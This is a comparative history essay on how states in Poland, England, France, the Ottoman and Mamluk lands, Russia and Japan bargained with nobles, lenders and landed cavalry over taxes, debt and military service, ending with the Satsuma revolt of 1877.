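Poland's nobles had reason to be cautious, since a king with money and soldiers might have treated them as Frederick William treated the diet in Brandenburg. An elected king also had less to gain from a long struggle over taxes, because he could not count on leaving the new powers to his son. Cox and colleagues leave Poland out of their sample for this reason. Poland's weakness may therefore have come from its constitution as well as from the kind of regional division that Gennaioli and Voth measure.

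*Paying for War and Building States*, a comparative study of taxation and debt, concludes that Poland's refusal to give the crown tax powers helped bring about its collapse. Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of the country in 1772. The Sejm changed course in 1788, when it voted for an army of 100,000 men. It taxed noble land in 1789 and abolished the veto held by each deputy in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, when the army was still far below full strength, and by 1795 the three powers had divided what was left.

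Most great landowners kept their land and serfs after the Polish state collapsed, although the new rulers confiscated the estates of some rebels and Russia later stripped many poor families of noble rank. A wealthy noble could reasonably have thought that a foreign king would leave his property alone, while a strong Polish king would certainly have taxed it.

### Lenders

Wars usually cost more than governments could raise in taxes during the fighting, so they borrowed. Lenders lost much of their bargaining power once they handed over the money, because they could seldom force a king to repay. They could refuse him another loan, but that threat was weak if he did not expect to need one soon.

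Some rulers got better loan terms by having provinces or towns borrow for them. In 1542 the emperor Charles V allowed the provincial assemblies of the Netherlands to collect a new tax and to sell annuities that promised buyers a regular income from it. Most of the proceeds from the annuities went to Charles, but he never handled the tax money that paid the buyers. Cox and colleagues found that nearly all the absolutist monarchies in their sample made similar arrangements with provinces or towns. So even kings whose parliaments no longer controlled taxation gave up some control of spending to get loans.

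England seemed to solve the problem nationally. Charles II stopped repaying more than £1 million of loans in 1672, and many of the goldsmiths who had lent it never recovered. In 1989 Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the settlement of 1688–89 made such defaults much less likely. A king could no longer change the terms of a loan on his own, and many members of Parliament either lent to the government or had friends who did. By their figures, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £78 million in 1750. The government paid 14 per cent interest on a long-term loan in 1693, 8 per cent on the Bank of England's first loan in 1694 and about 3 per cent by 1739.

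North and Weingast also thought that the settlement made private property safer. Gregory Clark tested this in 1996 using the returns on farmland and on payments secured on land. If owners had feared confiscation before 1688, buyers would have demanded higher returns, and returns should have fallen afterwards. Clark found no fall and concluded that private property had been secure long before. His evidence does not show whether the crown had become a safer borrower.

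In a 2006 paper, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh compared British and Dutch interest rates. Britain's rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and rose with wars and political crises, so lenders do not seem to have treated the new constitution as a guarantee. David Stasavage found that borrowing cost less when the Whigs, who had close ties to the government's creditors, were in control than when the Tories were. Many Tories represented landowners who resented paying taxes to service the debt. In his view, Parliament's power protected lenders mainly when their allies had a majority.

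*Paying for War and Building States* offers some support for Stasavage's argument. In six European countries between 1650 and 1800, taxes per person grew faster where the governing coalition consisted of people who were owed more than they paid. Six countries are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense because people who held government debt had a reason to vote for the taxes that paid the interest. This may also explain why English debt and taxes grew together.

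France defaulted repeatedly. After Louis XIV died in 1715, the government reduced its debts and set up a special court that fined thousands of financiers for their wartime profits. In 1770 it suspended some payments and cut the interest on other debts. Many lenders kept lending to the crown but charged more for the risk. By the 1780s Britain had a larger debt than France relative to its income and still borrowed more cheaply.

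By the 1780s French nobles paid some direct taxes, though usually less than their wealth justified. In 1787 the king's finance minister asked an assembly of leading nobles and churchmen to support a new tax on all land. They refused, and some argued that only the Estates-General, which had last met in 1614, could approve it. In August 1788 the crown ran out of cash, suspended part of its payments and agreed to summon the Estates for the following May. On the night of 4 August 1789, nobles in the new National Assembly gave up their tax privileges and many of the dues their peasants owed them.

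## Land granted for cavalry service in the Ottoman, Mamluk and Russian states

The Ottoman sultans tried to keep their cavalrymen from acquiring hereditary property like the dues that French nobles gave up in 1789. The Ottoman state began around 1300 as a small lordship in north-western Anatolia, and by the 1540s it covered south-eastern Europe, Syria, Egypt and Iraq. The sultans claimed most of the farmland they conquered for the state and let a cavalryman, or *sipahi*, collect the taxes of a few villages for as long as he served. The Ottomans called this grant a *timar*, and historians call grants of this kind service tenure.

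A sipahi collected part of the harvest in kind, a fixed cash payment from each farm, and various fees and fines. He could not sell the land or evict a peasant who kept farming it, and peasants passed their farms on to their sons. In return he kept order in his villages and came to war with his own horse, armour and weapons. A holder with a larger income also had to bring armed retainers. *The Timar System* (Kurmuş and Pullukçuoğlu Yapucu, 2020) reproduces an order of December 1559 in which the sultan told the governor of Anatolia to have every timar-holder ready with armour and retainers, and to report back in writing. Mobilising the provinces took three to four months, so an order sent in midwinter produced an army by spring.

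The sultan could take a timar back, and a sipahi who missed a campaign without good reason risked losing his. A son did not inherit his father's timar but could claim one of his own, usually smaller. In 1596, after the battle of Mezőkeresztes in Hungary, the grand vizier (the sultan's chief minister) held a muster and dismissed the absentees, 30,000 of them by some accounts. Some of them joined the rebellions then spreading through Anatolia.

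Timars supported a large cavalry with very little cash. The historian Gábor Ágoston gives the figures in a chapter of *Global Military Transformations* (Black 2023). In 1527–28 the empire's revenues came to about 11.4 million gold ducats, of which 3.5 million went directly to timar-holders. To collect this money itself, the treasury would have had to sell grain in thousands of villages, carry the coins to the capital and pay them out again. Under Süleyman I (1520–1566), timars supported 70,000 to 80,000 cavalrymen, which works out at roughly 45 to 50 ducats a man, though commanders received far more than ordinary sipahis. The salaried standing army had only about 15,000 men.

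Service tenure also made the cavalry less dangerous to the sultan. Sipahis lived in scattered villages, trained separately and met only for campaigns. Anatolian horsemen going to war in Europe and Balkan horsemen going to war in Asia both crossed at the Dardanelles, so neither group came near Istanbul. Kurmuş and Pullukçuoğlu Yapucu think this was deliberate. The sultan kept the janissaries, his salaried infantry, in the capital, partly to balance the timar-holders and frontier lords. Until the seventeenth century he recruited them mostly by taking boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converting them to Islam and training them for his service.

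### Mamluk horsemen and guns

The Mamluk sultans of Egypt and Syria also paid their cavalry with revenue from villages. *Mamluk* means "owned", and most of these horsemen came as slave boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea or from the Caucasus. Their masters trained them as mounted archers and then freed them. Their sons did not normally enter the elite, so the state had to keep buying new boys, and the grants returned to the sultan when the holders died.

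In *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956), David Ayalon argued that pride in horsemanship destroyed the Mamluk elite. An arquebus, the heavy matchlock gun of the time, was hard to fire and reload on a moving horse, so a Mamluk who used one would have had to fight on foot and give up the skill that set him apart from commoners. The Mamluks therefore left handguns to soldiers of lower status and revived their traditional riding exercises. The Ottomans defeated them at Marj Dabiq in Syria in 1516 and at Raydaniyya, outside Cairo, in 1517. Ayalon attributed these defeats mainly to Ottoman firearms.

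Ayalon's explanation of the Mamluk defeat is weaker than his account of who used guns. According to Ágoston, the Mamluks had dozens of field guns and a force of arquebusiers at Marj Dabiq. They had less firepower and fewer men than the Ottomans. Their sultan died during the battle, possibly of a stroke, some of their soldiers stopped to loot, and the governor of Aleppo went over to the enemy with his troops. At Raydaniyya the last Mamluk sultan dug in his guns, but the Ottoman sultan Selim I learned of the plan and went round them. *Mounted Archery and Firearms*, an article in the journal *Vulcan*, adds that Ayalon never compared the two technologies, so he did not establish that an arquebus of 1516 was better than a mounted archer's bow.

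A general eastern reluctance to adopt new weapons also does not easily explain the result, since the winners were Muslims whose own army depended heavily on cavalry. Zouache (2015), in *Western vs. Eastern Way of War in the Late Medieval Near East*, rejects dividing military history into East and West. The part of Ayalon's argument that remains is that the Mamluk elite left the guns to other men. Status probably influenced that choice, but European nobles also left most of the shooting to commoners, and many of them kept their estates.

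The conquest of Egypt weakened the position of the Ottomans' own landed cavalry. Selim did not divide Egypt into timars, and by 1527–28 it supplied 42 per cent of the cash reaching the imperial treasury. The sultan now had much more money to pay soldiers who did not need land.

### Why the timar cavalry shrank

From 1578 to 1639 the Ottomans were at war most of the time, with the Safavid rulers of Iran or with the Habsburgs in Hungary. These wars involved long sieges and many musketeers. Ágoston counts about 15,000 janissaries in 1578, more than 42,600 in 1606 and 70,000 to 79,000 in the late 1690s. By the late 1690s only about a third of them could go on campaign. Another third garrisoned frontier fortresses, and the rest were pensioners. The total number of salaried troops rose from 21,700 in 1574 to about 100,000 in 1687. Governors also hired peasants with muskets for a single campaign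 and then dismissed them, which gave Anatolia a steady supply of unemployed armed men.

Estimates of the size of the timar cavalry vary widely. One much-repeated series gives 45,000 in 1609 and 8,000 by 1630. The historians Barkan and İnalcık used official treatises of 1608–09 and 1653 to reach totals of 100,000 and 175,000 for the sixteenth century, counting retainers. The treatises give the number of men the timars ought to have produced, and muster registers show that many stayed away. The very low figures are doubtful for a different reason, since they fit a long-standing complaint by the sultans' advisers that unworthy outsiders were taking over the timars and ruining the army. Linda Darling's *Nasihatnameler, İcmal Defterleri, and the Timar-Holding Ottoman Elite* (2014) treats such complaints as a traditional way of criticising political change and compares them with registers of who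 held timars. The registers show that holders' sons had never been a majority. Newcomers did increase in the 1560s, but most were sons of men outside the military class, not the janissaries and servants of great officials whom the advisers blamed. The complaints were also older than the supposed decline, since some of the rebels of 1511 had made them.

Firearms, the most familiar explanation for the decline, explain why the government wanted more infantry better than they explain why it stopped using timars to pay for its cavalry. Horsemen with swords could do little against musketeers behind earthworks, but according to Ágoston, between 43 and 48 per cent of the men in the field armies of the 1690s were still mounted. Many of these horsemen served in the private households of governors and local notables instead of holding timars. Darling finds that sipahis had also taken on new work at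 sieges, which their critics dismissed as digging ditches.

Inflation is the other common explanation. Spanish silver pushed up prices, and in the 1580s the Ottoman government roughly halved the value of its silver coin against gold. The fixed cash dues a timar-holder collected lost much of their value, though the grain he collected rose in price with other goods. Kurmuş and Pullukçuoğlu Yapucu estimated the cost of food for an average holder, his retainers and their horses, plus the wear on their weapons, on seven campaigns between 1470 and 1670. The average timar's income easily covered the cost of each campaign.

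This is a serious objection to the inflation theory, but it rests on an average. Ágoston writes that holders of small timars could not equip themselves and had little desire to report for service, which may be true even if the average holder could afford a campaign. A timar also yielded little of its registered income if rebels had driven off the peasants. Even a sipahi who could afford to go might have seen little point in it, since a siege in Hungary offered few new timars and less plunder than the conquests of his grandfather's day.

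Selim I expanded the empire from about 880,000 to 1,490,000 square kilometres in eight years, and the sultans granted some of the new territory as timars. Once easy conquest ended, after the middle of the sixteenth century, they had far less land to grant, while the wars went on and most of the added troops expected wages. According to a history quoted on the Turkish readers' site 1000Kitap, the Ottomans moved revenue from the sipahis to tax farmers because there were too few sipahis left and the army had to grow, although the sipahis were not yet obsolete. It adds that the sultan's salaried troops also stood to gain from the change. The best way to combine these causes seems to be that firearms and sieges increased the demand for infantry, and the treasury had to find cash to pay them when conquest was no longer profitable and Ottoman coins bought less.

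### Tax farmers and notables

The government could obtain cash from a vacant timar by keeping it and auctioning the right to collect its taxes. The winner, a tax farmer, paid an agreed sum and kept whatever else he collected. Darling found that revenue from tax farms grew little faster than prices until at least the middle of the seventeenth century, so the state can hardly have converted many timars to tax farms by then.

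Tax farms usually ran for a few years, which encouraged the farmer to take as much as he could from the villages before his term ended. In 1695, while losing a war against Austria, Venice, Poland and Russia, the government began to sell tax farms for life. The buyer paid a large sum at once and a smaller one each year until he died. He had more reason to leave the peasants able to pay the following year, and the government got money for the war immediately, in effect by borrowing against future taxes. High officials in Istanbul bought many of the life-term tax farms and sublet them to men in the provinces who knew the villages.

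The local men who gained from this became known as notables, or *ayan*. They lent money to peasants, acquired estates, hired armed followers and often passed their position on to their sons. Because too few timar-holders now reported for service, the government asked the notables for troops. With these forces it could send 80,000 to 90,000 men against its European enemies in the 1690s, compared with Süleyman's usual 60,000. By the end of the eighteenth century some notables governed whole provinces. A sultan could ruin a sipahi by cancelling his grant, but he needed an army or a rival notable's help to remove a powerful notable.

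### Janissaries against reform

The sultans might have used their cash to build a better infantry, but the janissaries resisted. Kadercan (2014), in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation*, explains this by the corps's bargaining power, arguing that an army can block reform when its members share a strong identity and the ruler depends on them to stay in power. Janissaries entered the corps as boys, lived in barracks, could not at first marry, and served under officers promoted from their own ranks. Because the throne did not automatically go to the eldest son, a prince needed the support of the troops in the capital. Seven of the ten reigns between 1617 and 1730 ended in deposition.

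In 1622 the janissaries suspected Osman II of planning to reform the army, and he was deposed and killed in the revolt that followed. They refused to use the pike and later the bayonet because both required drilling and fighting in close formation. In the 1730s or soon after, Mahmud I hired a French officer to train his 300 bombardiers, was impressed and decided to expand the corps to 10,000, but janissary opposition kept it at 300. By the second half of the eighteenth century about 400,000 men held janissary pay tickets, but perhaps only 20,000 to 50,000 of them could fight. People traded the tickets like bonds, and civilians held them as investments.

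To avoid a direct confrontation with the janissaries, Selim III left them in place after 1792 and built a separate force, the New Order, with European weapons and instructors. It had about 25,000 men by 1806. In May 1807 auxiliary troops in the capital rioted with janissary support. Selim abandoned the New Order, but the janissaries still deposed him.

Kadercan's theory explains 1622 well, but 1807 is harder to explain. By then the janissaries had long given up the recruitment and barracks life that he thinks held them together. Many were married and kept shops. These connections may have helped them, since a sultan who attacked the corps would also be attacking tradesmen, their customers and everyone who owned a pay ticket. The janissaries were also not always slow to change. Ágoston reports that they fired row by row in 1526 and used volley fire in battle by 1605. They seem to have opposed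 reform mainly when it threatened their pay or created a rival to them.

### From the pact of 1808 to the end of the timars

In 1808 Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, a notable who controlled the Danube town of Ruse, made the first attempt to restore Selim III by marching on Istanbul with his own troops. The reigning sultan, Mustafa IV, had Selim killed before they could free him, so Alemdar put Selim's cousin Mahmud II on the throne and became grand vizier. That autumn he invited other notables to the capital and drew up a pact. They promised to be loyal, help recruit soldiers and send the sultan his taxes. In return the sultan's ministers were to tax fairly, and the parties guaranteed one another's positions.

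The pact was similar to the tax bargains of western Europe, but the notables had no assembly that could hold the sultan to it. Few of the great notables came, and only four signed. In November the janissaries rose again and Alemdar died in the fighting. Mahmud had Mustafa IV killed. Mahmud was then the only living male of the dynasty, so although the janissaries could still frighten him, they had nobody to put in his place.

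Mahmud spent the next decade and more subduing the notables one at a time, often by waiting for a man to die and refusing to recognise his heir. Poor performance against the Greek rebels after 1821 gave him a case against the janissaries. He won over the leading clergy and many residents of Istanbul, and strengthened the artillery corps, which was loyal to him. When the janissaries revolted against new drill in June 1826, the artillery shelled their barracks. His troops killed thousands of them, and he abolished the janissary corps.

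The Ottoman government abolished the timars in 1831 with little resistance, since the sipahis had no concentrated force and the sultan hardly needed their service by then. The treasury took over the revenues, and the government gave many of the remaining holders pensions. Japan tried a similar commutation with its samurai in the 1870s.

### Russian cavalrymen and their serfs

Russia's landed cavalry did much better. In the late fifteenth century Ivan III of Moscow annexed Novgorod, confiscated much of its land and gave it to horsemen who owed him service. The Russians called this kind of estate a *pomestie*. From 1556 landholders had to provide one armed horseman for about every 160 hectares of good land. These cavalrymen, whom historians call the middle service class, ranked below the great families of the court.

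A service estate was worth little without peasants to work it. Peasants could originally leave a landlord around St George's Day in November, once they had paid their dues. In the later sixteenth century war and heavy taxes drove many of them off, some to newly conquered land in the south and east. The government began to ban departures in particular years and from 1592 banned them generally. But a landlord had only a few years to find a runaway and claim him in court. Magnates lured peasants away and moved them between distant estates until the time ran out. Ordinary cavalrymen could not afford long searches, and from the 1630s they repeatedly petitioned the tsar to remove the limit.

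In 1649 Russia's landholding cavalrymen won a new law code that allowed landlords to recover runaway peasants however long ago they had left. In the same period the government was building European-style infantry and cavalry regiments with conscripts who served for life, and by the 1660s these made up most of the army. The landholding cavalrymen therefore gained their greatest privilege while their military value was falling.

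Richard Hellie gave the best-known explanation of Russian serfdom in *Enserfment and Military Change in Muscovy* (1971). He attributed it to a series of government decisions, made largely under pressure from the middle service class of cavalrymen. In his account, firearms threatened to make these men obsolete, so they fought harder for the privileges that set them apart from those below them. When riots broke out in Moscow in June 1648 and spread to other towns, the frightened government needed the cavalrymen's support and gave them what they wanted.

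Jesse Clarkson, reviewing *Enserfment and Military Change in Muscovy* in 1972, objected that the government had not enforced, or could not have enforced, many of the decrees in the book's argument. For some of the most important steps, Hellie relied on decrees he himself called "putative". *Peasants and landlords* (Yakhshiyan 2020) places the displacement of the noble cavalry mainly in the second half of the seventeenth century and stresses that nobles still had to serve for life in 1649. If so, the government may have been supporting an army it still used, as well as buying off men it no longer needed.

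A shortage of labour is the main rival explanation. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that where land is plentiful, peasants who are free to move will leave any landlord who charges much rent, so landowners need the law to hold them. This explains why the cavalrymen wanted serfdom but not why the government granted it in 1649. The state also found people easier to tax if they stayed put, and the 1649 law code tied townspeople to their towns as well. Richard II's promises to the English rebels of 1381 had lasted only until they went home, whereas the tsar's concession probably lasted because it also served the treasury and, in time, the magnates.

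Ottoman law also let a sipahi reclaim a runaway peasant, usually within ten or fifteen years, so the legal starting points were less different than the outcomes suggest. But the sipahis had no new job to replace their old one, while Russian nobles became officers in the new regiments and officials in the government, as Peter the Great required. In 1714 he made service estates legally hereditary, as many already were in practice, but required each owner to leave his land to a single heir so that the other sons had to earn a living in state service.

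Nobles also filled much of the Guards, the regiments that Peter stationed in his new capital. After he died in 1725, the Guards helped decide who would rule, much as the janissaries did in Istanbul. But unlike the janissaries, who had no reason to protect the sipahis' land, the guardsmen came from landowning families. In 1730 they backed Empress Anna against a group of magnates who wanted to limit her powers. By 1731 she had repealed the single-heir rule and left the estates hereditary. In 1736 she cut compulsory service to twenty-five years and allowed one son per family to stay at home.

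Peter III ended compulsory service for nobles altogether in February 1762. Most kept serving because they wanted salaries and rank. The Guards overthrew Peter that summer in favour of his wife, Catherine. Many serfs had believed that they worked for the nobles because the nobles served the tsar. Rumours spread that the tsar had freed the serfs as well and that the landlords were hiding the decree. Catherine sent troops to put down the unrest that followed, and serfdom continued until 1861.

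## Japan from the sword hunt of 1588 to the samurai revolt of 1877

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, had no estates when their government stopped needing them in the 1870s. Most of their ancestors had moved off the land around 1600 to live on yearly payments of rice from their lords. In 1876 the government converted those payments into bonds, and within a few years former samurai had sold most of the bonds. Russian nobles, by contrast, kept their estates after Peter III released them from compulsory service in 1762.

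### The sword hunt

From the late fifteenth century, regional lords called daimyo fought over Japan for more than a hundred years and needed far more soldiers than the mounted warrior families could supply. Villagers who could not afford a horse joined as foot soldiers with spears and bows. Around 1481, the daimyo Asakura Toshiage advised his heirs not to spend 10,000 cash on a famous sword when the same money would buy spears for a hundred men.

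Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, uses Japan to test whether guns created strong states. Matchlock guns reached Japan in 1543, by the traditional date, but played little part in battles until the 1560s. By then the daimyo had raised large infantry armies and brought their followers under tighter discipline. Morillo concludes that stronger government came first and that guns fitted into armies already suited to them. The order of events supports him, but he admits there is little hard evidence for the size of armies just after 1477, so it is unclear how fast they grew before guns arrived.

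These wars left many villagers with weapons and combat experience. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had risen from a humble family to rule most of Japan, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns. Samurai Revolution's *The Haitōrei Edict*, an online exhibit, reprints a translation of the order. Hideyoshi said that armed farmers were slow to pay taxes and quick to revolt. He also promised that the metal would go into nails and bolts for a great statue of the Buddha, so that the farmers would benefit in the next life as well.

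Hideyoshi's officials collected much less than he demanded. A surviving list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises the work of Japanese historians who think the hunt's main purpose was to stop farmers from wearing swords in public, because a sword marked its wearer as a warrior. Lords enforced even this rule unevenly, and in 1633 the lord of Kumamoto penalised villagers who did not carry a short sword. The samurai therefore never had a monopoly of weapons, but they gained a near-monopoly of the right to wear the long and short swords together, which was a mark of rank.

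Hideyoshi's land survey probably did more than the sword hunt to separate warriors from farmers. From 1582 his officials measured fields, estimated how much rice each could produce, and registered the farmer who worked it as the taxpayer. Several warriors had often claimed shares of the same harvest, but under the survey the farmer owed tax to a single lord. In 1591 Hideyoshi also forbade warriors to become farmers or townsmen, and farmers to leave their fields for trade. Some historians read this order as a temporary measure to keep men available for his invasion of Korea the next year. In practice, many men who had both fought and farmed had to choose one or the other.

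### From village land to rice stipends

Most of those who chose to remain warriors moved to the town around their lord's castle. Ike (1947), in *Taxation and Landownership in the Westernization of Japan*, estimates the number of samurai households at about 400,000 and writes that by the seventeenth century they lived in castle towns on hereditary rice stipends. Their lords were some 260 daimyo and the shogun, the military ruler, who came from the Tokugawa family after 1603. Morillo explains that lords could withdraw a stipend more easily than they could take back land. They could also take on more followers without finding an estate for each, and watch the men living beside the castle.

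A landed warrior who quarrelled with his lord could feed his followers from his own harvest and wait for the lord to send troops. A samurai on a stipend collected his rice from the lord's storehouse, so the lord could punish him by withholding it. In the bargaining model, moving from land to a stipend reduces the warrior's outside option almost to nothing, and the lord hardly needs to fight. A stipend was an even weaker claim than an Ottoman timar, since a timar-holder at least lived among the peasants who paid him.

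When a domain ran short of money, its lord often "borrowed" part of his retainers' stipends, sometimes as much as half, and seldom repaid it. But lords rarely abolished stipends altogether, because they needed samurai as officials and because senior retainers acting together could force a bad lord to retire. Partly for these reasons, the stipends lasted for more than 250 years.

The shogun limited the lords' power to resist him. In 1615, soon after destroying his last rivals at Osaka, Tokugawa Ieyasu's government ordered each lord to keep one castle and demolish the rest. Richelieu gave a similar order in France in 1626. The lords also needed permission to repair the castle they kept. Fukushima Masanori, one of the greatest lords, repaired Hiroshima castle without proper approval and in 1619 lost a domain rated at almost 500,000 koku of rice. A koku was about 180 litres, roughly what one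 adult ate in a year. The 1615 order also helped the lords within their domains, because many of the demolished castles had belonged to their powerful vassals.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese stopped using firearms after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than two centuries. He thought this proved that a society can control its technology. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubted that the example of a closed country during a long peace could prove so much.

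Japanese historians reject this story. Enomoto cites a survey of part of the Kumamoto domain that found 1,630 guns in villagers' hands in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the samurai only 200. In a mountain district in the south, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Farmers used them to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from their crops.

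Perrin was right that gunmaking declined. The shogunate restricted who could make and buy guns, and gunsmiths in the city of Sakai went from making nearly 3,900 in 1653 to at most about 500 a year by 1700. The simplest explanation is that the wars had ended. The historian Conrad Totman wrote in a review that guns "went out of style because war ended" (quoted in a blog post, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, lupusyonderboy 2021). Morillo agrees that Japan's rulers had no reason to develop weapons further once they stopped competing with one another.

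Farmers with hunting guns still had little military power, because they had no officers, drill or reserves of gunpowder. They usually left their guns at home even when they rioted. People began to treat village guns as weapons only in the 1840s, when masterless samurai and other armed strangers were making the countryside unsafe.

### Armies without lords

In the 1850s American warships forced the shogunate to open Japanese ports, and its opponents accused it of weakness. The domain of Choshu, at the western end of the main island, attacked foreign ships in 1863. That year a young Choshu samurai, Takasugi Shinsaku, formed a unit that recruited both samurai and commoners. Similar units armed with imported rifles followed, and in 1866 they helped Choshu defeat a much larger army sent by the shogun.

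The commoners gained little from the victory. Choshu dissolved most of these units in 1869, after the civil war described below, and kept only some of the men for a new force. About 2,000 of the soldiers mutinied. Kido Takayoshi, a Choshu samurai who had become a leader of the new government, helped crush the mutiny, and the domain executed more than a hundred of the mutineers.

The last shogun gave up power in 1867, and in 1868 Choshu, Satsuma and their allies set up a new government in the name of the Meiji emperor. They defeated the shogun's supporters in a civil war that ended in 1869. Nakamura (1985), in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (1)*, notes that 190 domains sent about 110,000 men to fight for the new government, but no daimyo commanded troops at the front. Samurai officers learned from the war that they could manage without their lords.

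In early 1869 the lords of four leading domains, including Satsuma and Choshu, offered their land and population registers to the emperor, and the government soon required the other lords to do the same. Many lords expected the emperor to return their domains and confirm their possession of them. Instead, the government made them governors of their domains, with a personal income of a tenth of the domain's revenue. This was generous for most, because their households had often been spending less.

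The government then told the domains how to spend their revenue, and several that could not pay their debts asked to be dissolved. In the summer of 1871, after gathering troops from Satsuma, Choshu and Tosa in Tokyo, it abolished all the domains at once and replaced them with prefectures under officials it appointed. The lords had no army that could easily oppose the government. Most kept a comfortable income, and they no longer had to pay the domains' debts.

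Most of the domains' debts disappeared. Nakamura estimates in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* that the government took over only 19 to 25 per cent of what the domains owed, counting their paper money. Many of the big moneylenders of Osaka went bankrupt. But the government allowed domains to repay 3.68 million yen that farmers had lent them as advance taxes, because it feared that unpaid farmers would take up arms.

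### Conscripts and taxpayers

The conscription law of January 1873 ended the samurai's special claim to military service. Its main author, Yamagata Aritomo, had commanded Takasugi's mixed unit in Choshu. The law made men liable at 20 for three years' active service, and the army chose among them by lot. It exempted heads of households, heirs, students, officials and anyone who paid 270 yen, so most of the burden fell on the younger sons of poor farmers.

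The government had explained that Westerners called conscription a "blood tax", and some villagers believed officials would come to drain their blood. More than a dozen riots followed in 1873 and 1874. In the worst, in Mimasaka in western Japan, rioters burned hundreds of buildings and killed 18 people from a hereditary outcaste group that the government had recently declared equal to other commoners. Rioters also objected to new schools and taxes, so conscription was only one cause of the violence. The army put down the riots, and the conscription law stayed in force.

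The land-tax law of July 1873 changed who owned the countryside by giving title deeds to farmers and village landlords. They had to pay the state 3 per cent of the land's assessed value each year in cash, plus 1 per cent in local tax. Officials calculated the value from the harvest. For land yielding a crop worth 100 yen, they subtracted 15 yen for seed and manure, then the taxes, and treated the rest as a 6 per cent return on the land's value. The 85 yen left after seed and manure therefore equalled 10 per cent of the value, so the land was assessed at 850 yen. The owner paid 25.50 yen to the state and 8.50 yen locally, about a third of the crop. Nakamura thinks officials underestimated harvests by about 30 per cent, which would mean that owners paid a smaller share in practice.

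Nobles elsewhere usually came out of such reforms with land. After the French Revolution, Nakamura writes, landlords held about 60 per cent of the land, much of which nobles had managed directly. Prussian peasants gave up between a third and a half of their farms to get free of their lords. Japanese lords and samurai got almost no land, because by the 1870s farmers had been buying, selling and mortgaging it as their own for generations. Officials in 68 domains planned or tried to turn samurai into farmers, but most of the samurai failed because good land was expensive and they were left to clear wasteland.

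Farmers still thought the tax too high, and protests against the new assessments rose from 2 in 1874 to 19 in 1876. In December 1876 a revolt spread across four prefectures in central Japan, and the authorities later punished 57,000 people for it. On 3 January 1877 the government cut the state tax to 2.5 per cent of land value and the local tax to a fifth of the state tax. The owner in the example now paid 25.50 yen in all instead of 34.

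### Stipends become bonds

Part of the money for this tax cut came from the samurai, whose stipends had been shrinking since the civil war. The shogun's former retainers, who were on the losing side, had lost about 82 per cent of their income by January 1870. By 1871 the other domains had also cut stipends, usually most for higher-ranking samurai. After 1871 the central government had to pay what remained. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, puts stipends at up to half of state revenue around 1873, while Nakamura gives about a third for 1876. The two figures are compatible because the government cut the payments in between.

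In 1872 the Ministry of Finance planned to cut the samurai's stipends by about a third and buy out the rest with bonds worth six years' payments. Saigo Takamori, a civil war hero from Satsuma and the government's most senior councillor, supported the plan enthusiastically. Other leaders thought it too harsh and stopped it. In December 1873 the government offered a voluntary buyout, at first only to samurai with small stipends. According to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*, the government paid half in cash and half in certificates. Many poor samurai took the offer and soon spent the money on living costs, and the government closed the scheme in July 1875. That September it began to pay all stipends in cash instead of rice, partly to protect itself against rising rice prices.

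In March 1876 the government banned the wearing of swords, the mark of samurai status, except by soldiers, policemen and officials in formal dress. In August it ended the samurai's stipend income by ordering all remaining stipend holders to exchange their stipends for bonds. It issued 313,517 people bonds worth 174.6 million yen, nearly three times its yearly budget. People with larger stipends received bonds worth fewer years' income, at a lower interest rate.

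| Yearly stipend | Interest on bonds | Recipients | Average bond (yen) | Average yearly interest (yen) | Interest as share of old income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 5% | 519 | 60,527 | 3,026 | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 6% | 15,377 | 1,628 | 98 | 46–74% |
| Under 100 yen | 7% | 262,317 | 415 | 29 | 88–98% |
| Saleable stipends, mostly in Kagoshima | 10% | 35,304 | 265 | 27 | about 100% |

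These are Nakamura's figures, except for the average interest in three rows and the last percentage, which are calculated from his numbers. The people in the first row, mostly former lords, lost more than half of their income but became some of the richest investors in the country. Ordinary samurai kept nearly all of their income on paper, but that income was already too small to live on. Their interest averaged 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day (a yen was 100 sen), when a labourer earned 24 sen a day and a poor family needed 100 to 120 yen a year. Most of their loss came from stipend cuts before 1876. Nakamura puts all stipends at 34.6 million yen a year before the reforms and 22.7 million in 1871, compared with 14.5 million in interest by 1879, including an allowance for the earlier buyouts.

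The bonds saved the government about 6 million yen in the first year, roughly three-quarters of what it gave up by lowering the land tax. Nakamura thinks the government chose to conciliate farmers and ignore the samurai. This made sense because farmers paid most of the taxes and served as conscripts.

### Satsuma, 1877

Samurai in Saga had already rebelled in 1874, led by Eto Shimpei, a former government councillor. In October 1876 men in Kumamoto, Akizuki and Hagi revolted within days of one another, apparently in response to the sword ban and the bonds. The Kumamoto rebels, fewer than 200, refused on principle to use guns. Government troops defeated each group within days or weeks.

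Satsuma, now Kagoshima prefecture, was much more dangerous. Samurai made up about a quarter of its people, compared with 5 or 6 per cent nationally, and many still lived in villages and farmed. Saigo had returned there in 1873 after losing an argument over whether to invade Korea. His supporters ran private military schools and filled local offices, and the prefecture sent little tax to Tokyo. The government tried to appease Kagoshima with 10 per cent bonds, the best terms any large group of samurai received.

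At the end of January 1877 the government tried to remove ammunition from Kagoshima's arsenals, and students from Saigo's schools seized it. His followers also claimed to have caught policemen sent to murder him. In February Saigo marched north with about 13,000 men, saying he wanted to question the government. He besieged Kumamoto castle, a seventeenth-century fortress. Its garrison of under 4,000, largely conscripts, held out for more than fifty days until a relief army arrived.

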